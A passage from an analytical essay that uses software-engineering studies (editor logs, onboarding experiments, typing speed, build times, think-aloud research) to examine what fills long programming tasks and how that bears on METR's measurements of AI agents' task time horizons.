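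The instructions to labelers also make short pauses disappear, but they tend to count them as writing, whereas the editor logs count them as understanding. A stretch of video counts as writing code if the developer writes for more than half of it, and reading usually gets its own label only if it lasts longer than about 30 seconds. If a developer types for 20 seconds and then looks at the result for 15, a labeler would record 35 seconds of writing. DFlow's rules would give 20 seconds of editing and 15 of understanding. Comparing METR's share for writing code with the 5% for editing in the logs therefore doesn't show whether its developers typed more. The 29% of a regular week that developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) spend on writing code probably isn't comparable with the 5% either.

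### What METR's developers already knew

The developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had contributed about 1,500 changes each. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, but the developers knew them well and often relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One mentioned knowing which data the code would have to handle, and that a particular line had to stay so the code would remain compatible with older versions in an unusual case. METR's baseliners have to learn such things during the task or do without them, so they should spend more of their time reading and searching than the developers in these recordings.

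The recordings also overrepresent tasks that need little planning. Before the trial assigned the tasks, METR asked the developers to split any that would take longer than two hours, where possible. Splitting a task is itself planning, and it happened before the recordings began. Several developers remarked that the tasks were smaller than their usual work. The labelers also started with the shorter videos, and the 74 usable recordings last 68 minutes on average. If a six-hour task involves an hour of thinking about its overall design, this sample would probably have missed that hour.

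### How AI changed the mix

When AI was allowed, developers spent smaller shares of their time on writing code and on reading or searching for information. That time went into writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Becker and colleagues report that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code they used.

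They also spent somewhat more time idle. One developer looked at Twitter while waiting for the AI, while another said the waits never lasted longer than about 20 seconds. These figures come from early 2025, when the developers mainly used the AI code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers now often leave an agent to work alone for much longer, so they have more time to do other things.

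To write a prompt, a developer has to decide at least roughly what should happen next, so some of the thinking that used to happen while looking at code now happens while typing instructions. Under METR's labels, that thinking would count as prompting, so a drop in the share of time spent reading doesn't show that developers had less to work out.

### Why these measurements have become harder

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

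Some developers refused to take part. Among those who did, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have contributed.

Developers' choice of which tasks to submit is the bigger problem for studying what fills long tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. If others do the same, new recordings of people working without AI will lack many of the longest tasks.

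Agents also make it harder to say how long a task took. Several developers told METR that they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. Suppose someone spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, 40 minutes on another task and 10 minutes checking the agent's work. The first task took an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the person's attention. A screen recording of that hour would mostly show the other task, and an editor log would mix keystrokes from both tasks.

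Researchers have kept collecting editor logs, but developers now work differently. *Evolving with AI* (2026) covers two years of logs from professionals who use an AI assistant, and treats the studies of Pharo and Visual Studio as baselines from before such assistants. METR has also looked for cheaper alternatives to trials. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 transcripts of seven METR technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff spent. The estimated savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. But as with the estimated durations in METR's task suites, the times without AI are not based on recorded work.

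## What does it cost to start work in an unfamiliar codebase?

The developers in METR's recordings had known their projects for years, while its baseliners see each task for the first time. Kwa and colleagues used some of METR's own work to see how much difference that makes. They took five issues (requests to repair or change something) from an internal code repository, split one of them in two, and recorded how long the maintainers took on each of the six resulting tasks. For four of the six, they also had an outside contractor do the work. The maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's: 1 if they could accept the solution as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental restructuring.

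| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 16 | 1 |
| Make a statistical routine reweight its data | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Second half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 19 | 0.75 |

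In total, the maintainers took 35 minutes and the contractors took 356. If the work itself takes about 35 minutes, the contractors spent the other 321 minutes, about 90% of their time, on something else.

Much of this time probably went to gaining context, which Kwa and colleagues use to mean information that experienced employees rely on but that the task description doesn't contain and most outside experts don't have. A maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same package, go straight to the right file, and know whether the organization would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The contractors also had gaps in more general knowledge, with questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool that tracks data and reruns the steps that process it) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data many times). The description of the second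 task was a single sentence about METR's bootstrapping routine. Understanding that sentence is a large part of the job for someone who has to look up bootstrapping.

Four pairs are very little data, and each contractor time seems to come from a single attempt. The contractor who spent 113 minutes did not produce a solution the maintainers could accept, so an acceptable one would have taken longer. The 69-minute time is for a slightly different version of the task. The ratios are also sensitive to rounding. If the first task took its maintainer three minutes instead of five, the ratio would rise from 16 to 27, although the contractor's extra time would change by only two minutes.

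The maintainers may also have been better engineers, but another comparison suggests that this doesn't explain most of the gap. When METR had both groups grade solutions, contractors took eight minutes on average and maintainers took three and a half. If the maintainers were ten times faster at everything, they should have graded about ten times faster too. However, the contractors may have graded less thoroughly, since their grades were less consistent.

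### Does the cost grow with the task?

The four ratios range from under 6 to almost 19, but the extra time stays between 64 and 93 minutes, with an average of 80. That looks more like a roughly fixed startup time than a slower pace of work. The contractors took 16 times as long on average for the five-minute tasks. At that ratio, the 20-minute task would have taken more than five hours, but the contractor handed in a solution, though not a good one, in under two.

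Still, this pattern depends on the only one of the four tasks that took a maintainer longer than five minutes. The first half of the split issue, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, would have been a much better test, but METR has no contractor time for it. A contractor would need a little over five hours for that task if unfamiliarity with the codebase added a fixed 80 minutes, but about 63 hours if it multiplied the maintainer's time by 16.

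Another of METR's checks does include longer tasks. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib. Annotators sorted the issues into time ranges by estimating how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Kwa and colleagues gave six of these issues to their own baseliners. The four that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes METR uses to represent that range. The two issues in the one-to-four-hour range took between two and three hours, and their average of 132 minutes is close to METR's representative figure of 120.

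A roughly fixed amount of time spent learning the codebase would produce this pattern, since an extra half hour or hour multiplies the length of a short task and barely changes a long one. But the range from one to four hours is so wide that an issue taking an insider 70 minutes and a newcomer 150 would count as agreement, despite the 80-minute difference. The annotators' figures are also guesses, and a bug can look trivial to someone who doesn't have to fix it. The eight-minute result shows that the extra time is sometimes close to zero.

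Some overhead has nothing to do with the codebase. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That is 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of a ten-minute task. This overhead need not grow much with the length of the task, and ten minutes would be only about 4% of a four-hour task.

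METR had designed its tasks to need little context, but the baseliners still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). This share may well grow with task length, because longer tasks tend to involve more tools. The review was small, though, and Kwa and colleagues don't break the share down by task length.

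METR includes the time people spend acquiring context in its longer tasks, but deliberately excludes it from single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, which it times only after the person has read the general instructions. Part of the difference between a 20-second task and a ten-minute one is therefore reading time that METR counts only for the longer task.

For large pieces of work, 80 minutes is surely too low an estimate of the time needed to get started in an unfamiliar codebase. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers, and later ran a survey to verify what they had heard. They conclude that understanding a system differs from understanding code. It means knowing the components, how data and control pass between them, and why the designers arranged them that way, which the code often doesn't show.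 They describe this as a process that never ends. They mention an example from earlier research, in which a developer wanted to reuse parts of a 500,000-line system and eventually found about 25,000 lines that were critical to understanding it, far more than anyone could read in 80 minutes.

Developers don't have to understand everything they use. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees distinguished knowing what a component does from knowing how it works inside, and the first is often enough. The time a newcomer spends learning the system therefore depends on how much of it a task touches and how deeply. Longer tasks usually touch more, so learning time should rise with task length, though probably less than proportionally. Kwa and colleagues note that new hires often need weeks before they contribute anything of economic value. A project that takes an insider a month might then take a capable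 newcomer two or three months, but is unlikely to take ten.

If learning the context takes a newcomer a fixed 80 minutes, it fills a third of a four-hour task and a sixth of an eight-hour one. If newcomers instead always need ten times as long as insiders, it fills 90% of both. The evidence supports a share closer to a third for work in a real codebase. The share should be lower in METR's own benchmark tasks, because they are self-contained and most have no insiders with a head start.

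### What newcomers do with the time

*An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* (Ko, Myers and colleagues, 2006) reports a laboratory study that closely observed developers working in code they had never seen. They had 70 minutes to fix three bugs and add two features in a small Java drawing program, which had 503 lines in nine files and no comments or documentation. About every three minutes, an arithmetic problem interrupted them, as a colleague might. The researchers then spent three to four hours on each video, logging every action.

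The ten developers in the analysis completed an average of 3.4 tasks. Excluding interruptions, they spent about a fifth of their time reading code, a fifth editing it, a quarter searching the text or following references between pieces of code, and a tenth testing the program. They usually began a task by searching for a word that seemed relevant, but on average 88% of their searches led to nothing they used later in the task. They spent about 25 of the 70 minutes looking at irrelevant code.

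Eight of the nine developers who worked on a scrolling bug resized the window, saw that the program had painted only part of the canvas, and searched for a method with "paint" in its name. All eight ended up at the same method, which had nothing to do with the bug. In another task, the color yellow didn't work properly, and half the developers first opened a file called PencilPaint. The fault was in PaintWindow, whose name doesn't suggest color settings.

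While adding a control for line thickness, developers had to go back an average of 18 times to lines they had already treated as relevant. Scrolling, switching between files, going through search results and returning to earlier places took 19 minutes per person, or 35% of their time, excluding interruptions. Some of this time overlaps with the 25 minutes spent in irrelevant code, so the two figures can't be added.

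Ko and colleagues summarize the process as searching, relating and collecting. A developer looks for a piece of code that seems relevant, follows its connections to other pieces, and keeps track of whatever the solution will need. If those connections stop looking promising, the developer goes back to searching. The developer decides where to go next using nearby cues such as names, comments and icons. Ko and colleagues borrow the term "information scent" for the imperfect impression of a source's value that these cues give.

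A METR experiment shows how much time such cues can save. Baseliners took 24 minutes to answer a question by looking through a collection of documents. Kwa and colleagues then replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and stopped telling people which report contained the answer. The question and the answer stayed the same, but the task now took 53 minutes. On METR's scale, that makes it more than twice as long, although it requires no more planning than before.

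The drawing program is tiny by professional standards, and all ten developers were students, so the exact shares shouldn't apply to a system with a million lines. Still, developers in industry also seem to look at far more than they change. Zou and Godfrey (2006), in *An Industrial Case Study of Program Artifacts Viewed During Maintenance Tasks*, found that the items developers only viewed outnumbered the ones they changed.

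Newcomers at a company can also ask colleagues for help. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, surveyed and interviewed software engineers at Microsoft. Teams there often gave a newcomer a mentor, typically the person who had known the code longest, and a set of low-risk bugs chosen to introduce them to the code. Newcomers rarely explored the code without guidance. They read design documents much more often than established team members did, and reviewers checked their early changes with extra care.

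Newcomers needed this help because much of what they had to learn existed only in their colleagues' memories. Two-thirds of the engineers called understanding the reasons behind a piece of code a serious problem. 56% said the same about understanding code that someone else had written, and 17% about understanding their own older code. Engineers looked at the code first. They estimated that they spent 42% of their understanding time reading it, 20% in a debugger and 16% on its change history. If that didn't help, they usually asked a colleague in person. They seldom wrote the answer down, so the next person had to repeat the process.

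METR's ratings represent the time a new hire would need for a task, but this new hire has no mentor, because the benchmark tasks involve no other people. A rating therefore includes an hour of searching even if a five-minute conversation could have replaced it.

### Would an AI agent have to pay the same price?

Samuel Albanie, replying to METR's first paper in an online discussion, argued that agents could avoid most of the onboarding. Albanie attributed the roughly tenfold gap between contractors and maintainers mainly to onboarding, which the contractors had to do during the task. The maintainers had done theirs earlier and could spread the time over many tasks. Albanie added that METR's employees had presumably also been selected for this kind of work.

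Language models read much faster than people do, but the agents in METR's tests didn't receive most of what a new employee gets to see, such as chat threads, emails, plans, notes of conversations and the code of related projects. Albanie calls this a "context overhang", useful information that agents could absorb quickly but aren't yet given. Albanie expects that agents given this context will gain at least most of what people gain from onboarding. Many long and valuable tasks depend heavily on context, so time horizons should rise well above METR's trend, sharply at first and then more smoothly.

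Albanie set up a prediction market on the next doubling time, and it resolved to "yes" after METR tested o3. The result only weakly supports the argument, because METR tested o3 on self-contained tasks, where an archive of emails would have helped little, so o3 must have improved for other reasons.

If Albanie is right, we overestimate how much an agent has to work out when we measure it in human hours. An agent that reads in seconds what takes a newcomer 80 minutes has only 160 minutes of a four-hour task left. But it can read only what someone has recorded. The engineers at Microsoft preferred to talk face to face and rarely kept notes, so an agent would need transcripts of their conversations, as Albanie suggests, or would have to work out from the code why it was written that way.

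METR's repository tasks also suggest that fast reading isn't enough. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 didn't need to look up the tools and techniques that the contractors did, but they did poorly when working within a larger codebase. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed all 30 runs. Those models date from 2024, so their failures are a poor guide to current agents. Albanie could also answer that the models lacked the maintainers' context.

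*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post, criticizes METR for choosing tasks that require little context. Most programmers know their codebase, so the post recommends giving baseliners the context that real tasks require. METR's trial with developers in their own repositories partly did this. Timing people who already know the code would also remove most of the time spent acquiring context, so the hours would better reflect the work itself. But it might make task times worse at predicting what agents can do. In METR's small test, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest and worse than the maintainers' times would suggest.

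### Choosing what to read next

Newcomers arguably make decisions the whole time they are acquiring context, though this section has so far treated the two as separate. They choose which word to search for, which file to open, and whether to follow a reference or go back. Ko and colleagues logged 2,870 actions by their ten developers, about one every 11 seconds of uninterrupted work. An hour of reading code could contain hundreds of small choices.

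Nearly all the decisions developers make while exploring an unfamiliar codebase require little planning ahead. A developer opens a file because its name looks promising and knows within seconds or minutes whether it is useful. If it isn't, they go back, which took developers in one study about nine seconds. Those developers could get 88% of their searches wrong and still finish most of the tasks. Looking several steps ahead would hardly have helped the eight people who searched for "paint", because they couldn't know what the method contained until they read it. They needed a better cue about where to look. Understanding a program can also involve forming and testing hypotheses about it, but testing one often means opening another file.

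Ko and colleagues cite several studies in which developers who planned their reading and followed a program's connections systematically were more productive than those who read whatever they needed at the moment. One of these is *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* by Robillard, Coelho and Murphy, in which five developers made a change to a medium-size open-source system. Working systematically takes extra time at first and saves time later, so choosing it requires some foresight. But it can become a habit that developers follow without having to think about it.

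Deciding when to stop reading is harder. In Ko and colleagues' model, developers start writing a solution once they believe they have found everything it needs, and they may discover a mistake only while writing it. In a 503-line program, they lose a few minutes and go back to searching. In a large system, a newcomer who doesn't know why the code looks the way it does can spend hours building on a wrong assumption. The consequences of deciding to stop reading may then appear as many steps later as they did for the developer of the clinic's database.

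## How much of the time is typing or waiting for tools?

Once newcomers have found the right place in an unfamiliar codebase, they still have to type the change and run the program to see whether it works. Both take time but don't necessarily involve decisions, so a four-hour task could require few decisions if typing and waiting filled most of it.

### Typing a 200-line change

We can roughly estimate typing time from typing speed, the length of a line and the number of lines. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences. They averaged 51.56 words per minute, including time spent correcting mistakes, with every five characters counted as a word.

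Lines of code are fairly short. Oak's *The shape of code* (2022), a blog post that plots line lengths in several codebases, gives averages of 31 characters for a networking package in the language Go, 33 for the web library React, and 41 for both the web framework Rails and the Python formatter Black. In a sample of about 64 million lines of C, *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) found that lines of 15 to 60 characters, not counting blanks, were the most common. At 40 characters per line, the calculation for a 200-line change is:

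1. 200 lines × 40 characters = 8,000 characters
2. 8,000 characters ÷ 5 = 1,600 words
3. 1,600 words ÷ 51.56 words per minute ≈ 31 minutes

Typing would therefore take about 26% of a two-hour task. But 200 lines is a lot for two hours of work on existing software. The research organization Epoch AI found that reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, the collection of issues from open-source projects, changed an average of 50 lines for issues that annotators had estimated at one to four hours, and five lines for those under 15 minutes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed proposed changes (PRs) for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, whose reference solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

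| Size of change | Fastest tenth of typists (90 words per minute) | Average typist (52) | Slowest tenth (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 18 min | 31 min | 77 min |
| 50 lines | 4 min | 8 min | 19 min |
| 17 lines | 1.5 min | 2.6 min | 6.5 min |

An average typist would spend about 6% of a two-hour task typing a 50-line change. This estimate could be too low, because the volunteers typed sentences with only simple punctuation, and brackets and underscores probably take longer. Developers also type commands, search terms and code they later delete. But code editors insert indentation and complete long names, and changing a line often takes only a few new characters. Even typing three times as much as the final change contains would take 23 minutes, or about a fifth of the two hours.

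Small changes can take a long time for reasons other than typing. *Recording and Interpreting Developer Behaviour in Programming Tasks* (Schröer and Koschke, 2024) analyzes 51 recordings of people who had to make one small edit to JabRef, a program for managing literature references. Some had to add a missing "Save" button, and others had to repair a button for copying the version number. The recordings lasted from under ten minutes to almost two hours, and 19 of them ended without a solution. Typing speed can account for only a small part of that range.

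### Why studies disagree about editing time

Developers using the Pharo editor spent about 5% of their logged time editing, which fits this estimate. Five percent of two hours is six minutes, enough for an average typist to type almost 40 lines. But *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021) found that editing took up 38% of debugging time and 36% of other programming time, more than seven times the share in the Pharo logs.

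The data come from 11 professional developers who had broadcast their open-source work online. All 11 had contributed to open-source software for at least seven years. Their projects ranged from a habit-tracking app with 2,500 lines of code to the Firefox browser with four million. Two researchers watched 15 archived sessions, totaling 30 hours, in which the developers explained to viewers what they were doing. The researchers marked when each activity began and ended, leaving out interruptions of more than five seconds. When they labeled the same material independently, their labels agreed well.

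The two figures differ mainly in what counts as editing. The Pharo figure includes only bursts of typing, whereas Alaboudi and LaToza counted all the time between opening a file and leaving it, whenever the developer changed the file. They counted visits without changes as browsing.

Suppose a developer opens a file, reads for 20 seconds, types for five, considers the result for 15 and moves on. Alaboudi and LaToza would record 40 seconds of editing. The Pharo study would record five seconds of editing and 35 of understanding. If the developer had left without typing, Alaboudi and LaToza would have recorded 40 seconds of browsing, although the developer would have spent most of that time the same way.

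We can check this explanation against the Pharo data. Minelli and colleagues separately reported pauses within a continuous stretch of work in one window, which made up 37.8% of the time. Adding the 4.9% for editing gives about 43%, slightly more than Alaboudi and LaToza's figures. The total should be somewhat higher, because it includes pauses in windows where the developer was only browsing or searching. Differences between individual developers are a less likely explanation, since none of the 18 developers in the Pharo study spent more than 11% of their time editing.

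The developers in the videos also couldn't have been typing for all of the time labeled as editing. In two hours, 36 to 38% is about 45 minutes, enough for an average typist to produce 280 to 290 lines. The 5% is therefore a much better estimate of typing time. The 36 to 38% measures how long developers spend on code they are changing, which includes reading, deciding and, in these recordings, talking to an audience.

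### Editing and running in turn

Developers usually edit the code, run the program, look at the result and edit again. *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021) used the same recordings to measure this cycle. The edit step includes reading code as well as changing it. The run step covers everything developers do with the running program, such as testing it or stepping through it in a debugger.

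| | Debugging | Other programming |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | 581 | 207 |
| Total time in cycles | 14.4 hours | 11 hours |
| Share of cycle time spent editing | 53% | 59% |
| Share of cycle time spent running | 42% | 26% |
| Cycles per episode | 7 | 2 |

Developers spent about a minute on each edit step on average, and edits took half as long during debugging as during other programming. Run steps averaged about half a minute in both. Alaboudi and LaToza give the average length of a full edit-run cycle as one minute for debugging and three for other programming, though dividing total time by the number of cycles gives about 1.5 minutes for debugging. Developers spent the rest of each cycle on activities such as searching for code or reading documentation.

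The 26% and 42% are upper limits on waiting, and the true share is probably much lower. Only 18% of run steps used automated tests. Developers usually ran the program by hand, so the run step includes clicking through menus and reading the output. It also includes checking values inside the running program, which took up 8% of the average debugging episode, compared with 34% for testing.

Longer debugging episodes usually contained more cycles (the correlation was 0.88). The longest quarter of episodes accounted for 80% of all debugging time. Developers tested the program an average of 12 times in each of these, compared with twice in the shortest quarter. The repeated testing resembles the earlier example of the invoice job, where each error message gives a clue about what to try next. Developers also prepared more in the long episodes, spending an average of 3.2 minutes before changing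 any code, compared with six seconds in the short ones.

These developers may have waited less than most. They worked on projects they contributed to, and having an audience gave them a good reason to avoid programs that take an hour to build. The sessions also lasted a few hours at most, so the recordings provide little evidence about tests that run overnight.

### Builds, test suites and continuous integration

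Before a change can run, the code often has to be built, which means compiling it into a form the computer can execute and assembling the parts into a working program. Many teams also use continuous integration, in which a server builds and tests each change, usually together with everyone else's. *Coding Fast and Slow*, a set of slides for a developer talk, puts typical delays at seconds for a build and minutes for continuous integration, and claims that developers wait for builds but never for continuous integration. The slides give no data, and real builds can take much longer. *The Most Important Developer Productivity Metric*, from the software company Honeycomb, describes the company's efforts to keep its own build times under 15 minutes.

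In *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (2023), Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green studied how developers at Google react to slow builds. According to DX's newsletter summary, *Build times and developer productivity*, developers often work on another project, check email, get coffee or go to lunch while they wait. The researchers used logs to measure how long developers took to leave their task during a build and to return after it finished.

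There was no threshold build time below which developers stayed on task, although the researchers had expected one. Every reduction in build time made developers more likely to stay on task and quicker to return if they left, but longer builds needed a proportionally larger reduction to have an effect.

For two weeks, the researchers also asked developers at the start of a build how long they thought it would take and what they did in the meantime. Developers chose an activity to fit their estimate, such as a short code review for a few minutes or lunch for an hour, but their estimates were often wrong. If someone goes to lunch for an hour during a ten-minute build, the task sits idle for 50 minutes after the build finishes. Jaspan and Green therefore recommend making build times more predictable, even where a company can't shorten them.

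Google then tested whether small improvements matter. It gave 15% of developers faster build machines without telling them, which shortened the median developer's builds by only a few seconds. For two months, the way they worked did not change. In the third month, these developers ran one more build per week than the others, submitted 24 more lines of code and needed 11% less active time for small and medium changes. The researchers extended the experiment by two months, and the difference persisted. *Measuring Developer Productivity* (Jaspan and Green, 2024), the slides for a later talk, reports that the results led Google to upgrade its machines.

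A few seconds per build can hardly add up to 11% of the time spent on a change unless developers build very often. If the effect is real, most of it probably comes from developers losing their train of thought less often. Active time, which DX calls "fingers on keyboard" time, includes everything developers do in the editor and the time they spend looking things up, so it is closer to what Alaboudi and LaToza call editing than to typing. The improvement was for small and medium changes, so it may not carry over to tasks of several hours.

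Continuous integration can delay feedback for longer. Google tests changes before developers submit them to the shared code, and more thoroughly afterwards. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that growing demand for tests has lengthened the second stage, so Google finds faults later and developers become less productive. Few developers would sit waiting for these results. They lose time mainly when a test fails, because they have to return to a change they thought was finished. A baseliner working alone on a self-contained task probably waits for builds and local tests, but rarely faces this kind of delay.

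### When does waiting lengthen the task?

A build or test makes a task take longer only if the person has to wait for it, and the developers at the tax software company usually kept working during their builds.

Suppose a developer's four-hour task includes 12 test runs of five minutes each, or an hour in total. If the developer just waits during every run, a quarter of the task is blocked. But if they spend three minutes of each run reading code they have to read for the task anyway, only 24 minutes are blocked, and the task takes 3 hours and 24 minutes.

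If the developer answers email during the runs, the task still takes four hours from start to finish but only three hours of attention. Baseliners have less reason to do this because they are trying to finish quickly, so their recorded times should include most of the waiting they can't fill with work on the task.

In the live-streamed sessions, three developers looked at their issue tracker or other communication channels while they waited for the program to compile and the tests to run. Alaboudi and LaToza point out that this didn't lengthen the cycles by itself, because the developers had to wait anyway. Developers did something unrelated to the program during only 1.5% of run steps in debugging and 5.3% in programming, probably because a typical run ended within half a minute.

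Blocked waiting can make one task longer than another that requires the same decisions. If the tests in the example finished immediately, a developer who had sat through every run would need three hours instead of four. METR would rate the two versions an hour apart, although the developer reads the same code and makes the same choices and mistakes in both. The difference can be much larger in machine learning, where the wait may be for a training run. Similarly, typing 200 lines takes an average typist 23 minutes longer than typing 50, even if a single decision determines all 200.

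People sometimes think while they wait for a tool. A developer watching a progress bar may be working out what to do if the test fails. This planning doesn't lengthen the task if the developer finishes it before the test ends.

### Slow feedback makes thinking first more valuable

Waiting adds no decisions, but it can change how much thought each decision deserves. A developer can try the first idea that comes to mind when a test takes half a minute, but a wrong idea wastes much more time when the test takes 20 minutes.

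A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose thinking for T minutes saves a developer n attempts on average, and each attempt takes e minutes of editing and w minutes of blocked waiting. Thinking first saves time if

T < n · (e + w)

For example, a bug may have seven equally likely causes, and the developer can test only one repair at a time. Trying the repairs in random order takes four attempts on average. Reading a log file for ten minutes would rule out four of the causes and cut the average to two.

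A developer might spend ten minutes reading the log to avoid two attempts at a repair. If each attempt takes a minute of editing and half a minute of waiting for the test, the two attempts would take three minutes, so reading the log first loses seven minutes. If the test takes 20 minutes, the same two attempts would take 42 minutes, so reading the log first saves 32 minutes. The developer could also read the log while the first 20-minute test runs, which would add no time.

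It is less clear whether developers make fewer attempts when feedback is slow. According to a summary of a talk by Jaspan and Green in *Understanding and Measuring Developer Productivity*, developers at Google went through more rounds of building and editing after builds became faster. The model predicts this increase, but it was small, at one more build per week, and the researchers didn't measure planning.

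The live-streamed sessions seem to be evidence against the idea that longer debugging cycles make developers plan more and try less. Cycles averaged 108.5 seconds in languages that Alaboudi and LaToza classed as compiled, such as C++ and Rust, and 70.3 seconds in interpreted ones, such as Python and JavaScript. Developers using compiled languages also went through more cycles per debugging episode, 7.2 compared with 6.

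This comparison is weak evidence, because the two groups worked on different bugs in different projects. Three developers worked in a plain text editor and had far more cycles than the rest, and two of them were among the five using compiled languages. Language is also a poor predictor of waiting, since all three developers who checked other channels while their program compiled and its tests ran were in the interpreted group.

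Reading a log file before trying a repair takes time but little planning ahead. The developer only has to see that the log might narrow down the causes. Very slow feedback can require more planning. If a fault appears only in an overnight test, the developer has to decide before leaving which values the program should record. To choose well, they have to imagine the possible results and which values they would need to explain each one. If they leave one out, they lose a day, whereas with a half-minute test they could add it and run the program again.

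## How much of the time is deliberate planning?

Deliberate planning is harder to time than typing or waiting because it leaves no trace of its own and mixes with reading and editing. For example, a developer deciding which values an overnight test should record may do all of this thinking while scrolling through the test code. A video would show someone reading, and an editor log would show scrolling and a few pauses. In the editor logs, any pauses caused by planning are counted as time spent understanding.

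Détienne, Burkhardt and Visser (2003), in *Cognitive Effort in Collective Software Design*, argue that researchers can't measure the effort of software design without a model of the mental activities involved. To measure planning time, researchers first have to decide what counts as planning. A developer who checks whether other parts of a program use a certain method may be trying to understand the program or deciding whether to change the method.

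### Listening to programmers think

Researchers can learn more about what happens during pauses by asking programmers to think aloud while they work. They record and transcribe the session, then cut the transcript into short segments. One person assigns each segment to a category, such as reading, planning or testing, and ideally a second person does the same independently to check that the categories are clear. Researchers then add up the segments in each category to get its share of the time.

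In the earlier example of a developer repairing a program that rejects some dates, the developer spent 25 seconds of one minute choosing between two repairs. If they had been thinking aloud, the recording might have looked like this:

| Seconds | What the developer does | What the developer says | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Types a condition | Nothing | None |
| 6–18 | Rereads it | "So this throws out anything with the day first" | Understanding |
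| 18–21 | Clicks through to the method that reads dates | Nothing | None |
| 21–33 | Considers where to make the repair | "I could change it here, but the import uses this too" | Planning |
| 33–46 | Keeps considering | Nothing | None |
| 46–50 | Follows a line of code with the mouse | "Right, it expects the month first" | Understanding |
| 50–60 | Types the conversion and moves a window | Nothing | None |

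A coder who counted only spoken planning would find 12 seconds of it, or 20% of the minute. Counting every pause as planning too would give 37 seconds, or 62%. The true figure is 25 seconds, or 42%, because the developer did half of the planning silently and spent one of the pauses rereading.

Estimates of planning based on what people say aloud will usually be too low, as this one is, but they can also be too high. Someone who has to explain a choice may consider options they would otherwise have ignored.

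When developers think aloud while fixing bugs, much of what they say seems to be about what to read next. Schröer and Koschke summarize a study by Lawrance and colleagues in which professional developers asked far more questions about where to find promising information than about hypotheses of how the program worked.

### Planning in the middle of the work

Planning is hard to time partly because developers don't finish it before they start building. The standard reference for this is Raymonde Guindon's 1990 study of software designers who thought aloud while designing a control system for lifts. The designers jumped between the overall structure and small details as ideas and new requirements occurred to them. Guindon considered this a natural way to handle a problem that is poorly defined at the start, not just a bad habit.

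*Dynamic aspects of individual design activities* (Visser, 2007) describes similar behavior at three consecutive stages of an industrial project. Mechanical designers specified what the software for a programmable controller (a computer that runs machinery) had to do, a software engineer designed the software, and a mixed team tested it, which in practice meant redesigning it. After specifying a machining operation for the first phase of production, one designer often adapted the specification right away for the matching operation in the second phase. If he had worked strictly phase by phase, he would have left that for later and might have had to work out the details again.

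Visser's *Designing as Construction of Representations* (2007) explains that designers act on what they have at the moment, including their knowledge, the unfinished design and any available information, rather than systematically breaking a problem into parts and working through them. Visser calls this way of working opportunistic, a term that goes back to a 1979 study of how people plan errands. Experience doesn't eliminate it. In an analysis of 15 studies, Visser found the same pattern even when designers already knew a suitable plan and remembered it.

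Researchers disagree about how opportunistic program design is. Simon Davies described it in 1991 as "broadly top-down with opportunistic local episodes", while Visser considers it opportunistic with some hierarchical episodes. The time before the first edit should include much of the planning if Davies is right, but could miss most of it if Visser is right. For example, if a developer planned for five minutes before the first edit and for one minute on each of 15 later occasions, timing only the start would capture a quarter of the planning.

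The JabRef recordings contain evidence for both views. Overall, participants followed an orderly sequence of investigating the code, editing it and checking the result. Within that sequence, though, they often used what they had just learned to find a better place to start over, or scrolled back and forth through the same code. A majority also reread the instructions and notes just before they began to edit. They may have been settling on a change or making sure they hadn't forgotten a requirement, but the log would look the same either way.

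### Measured shares of planning talk

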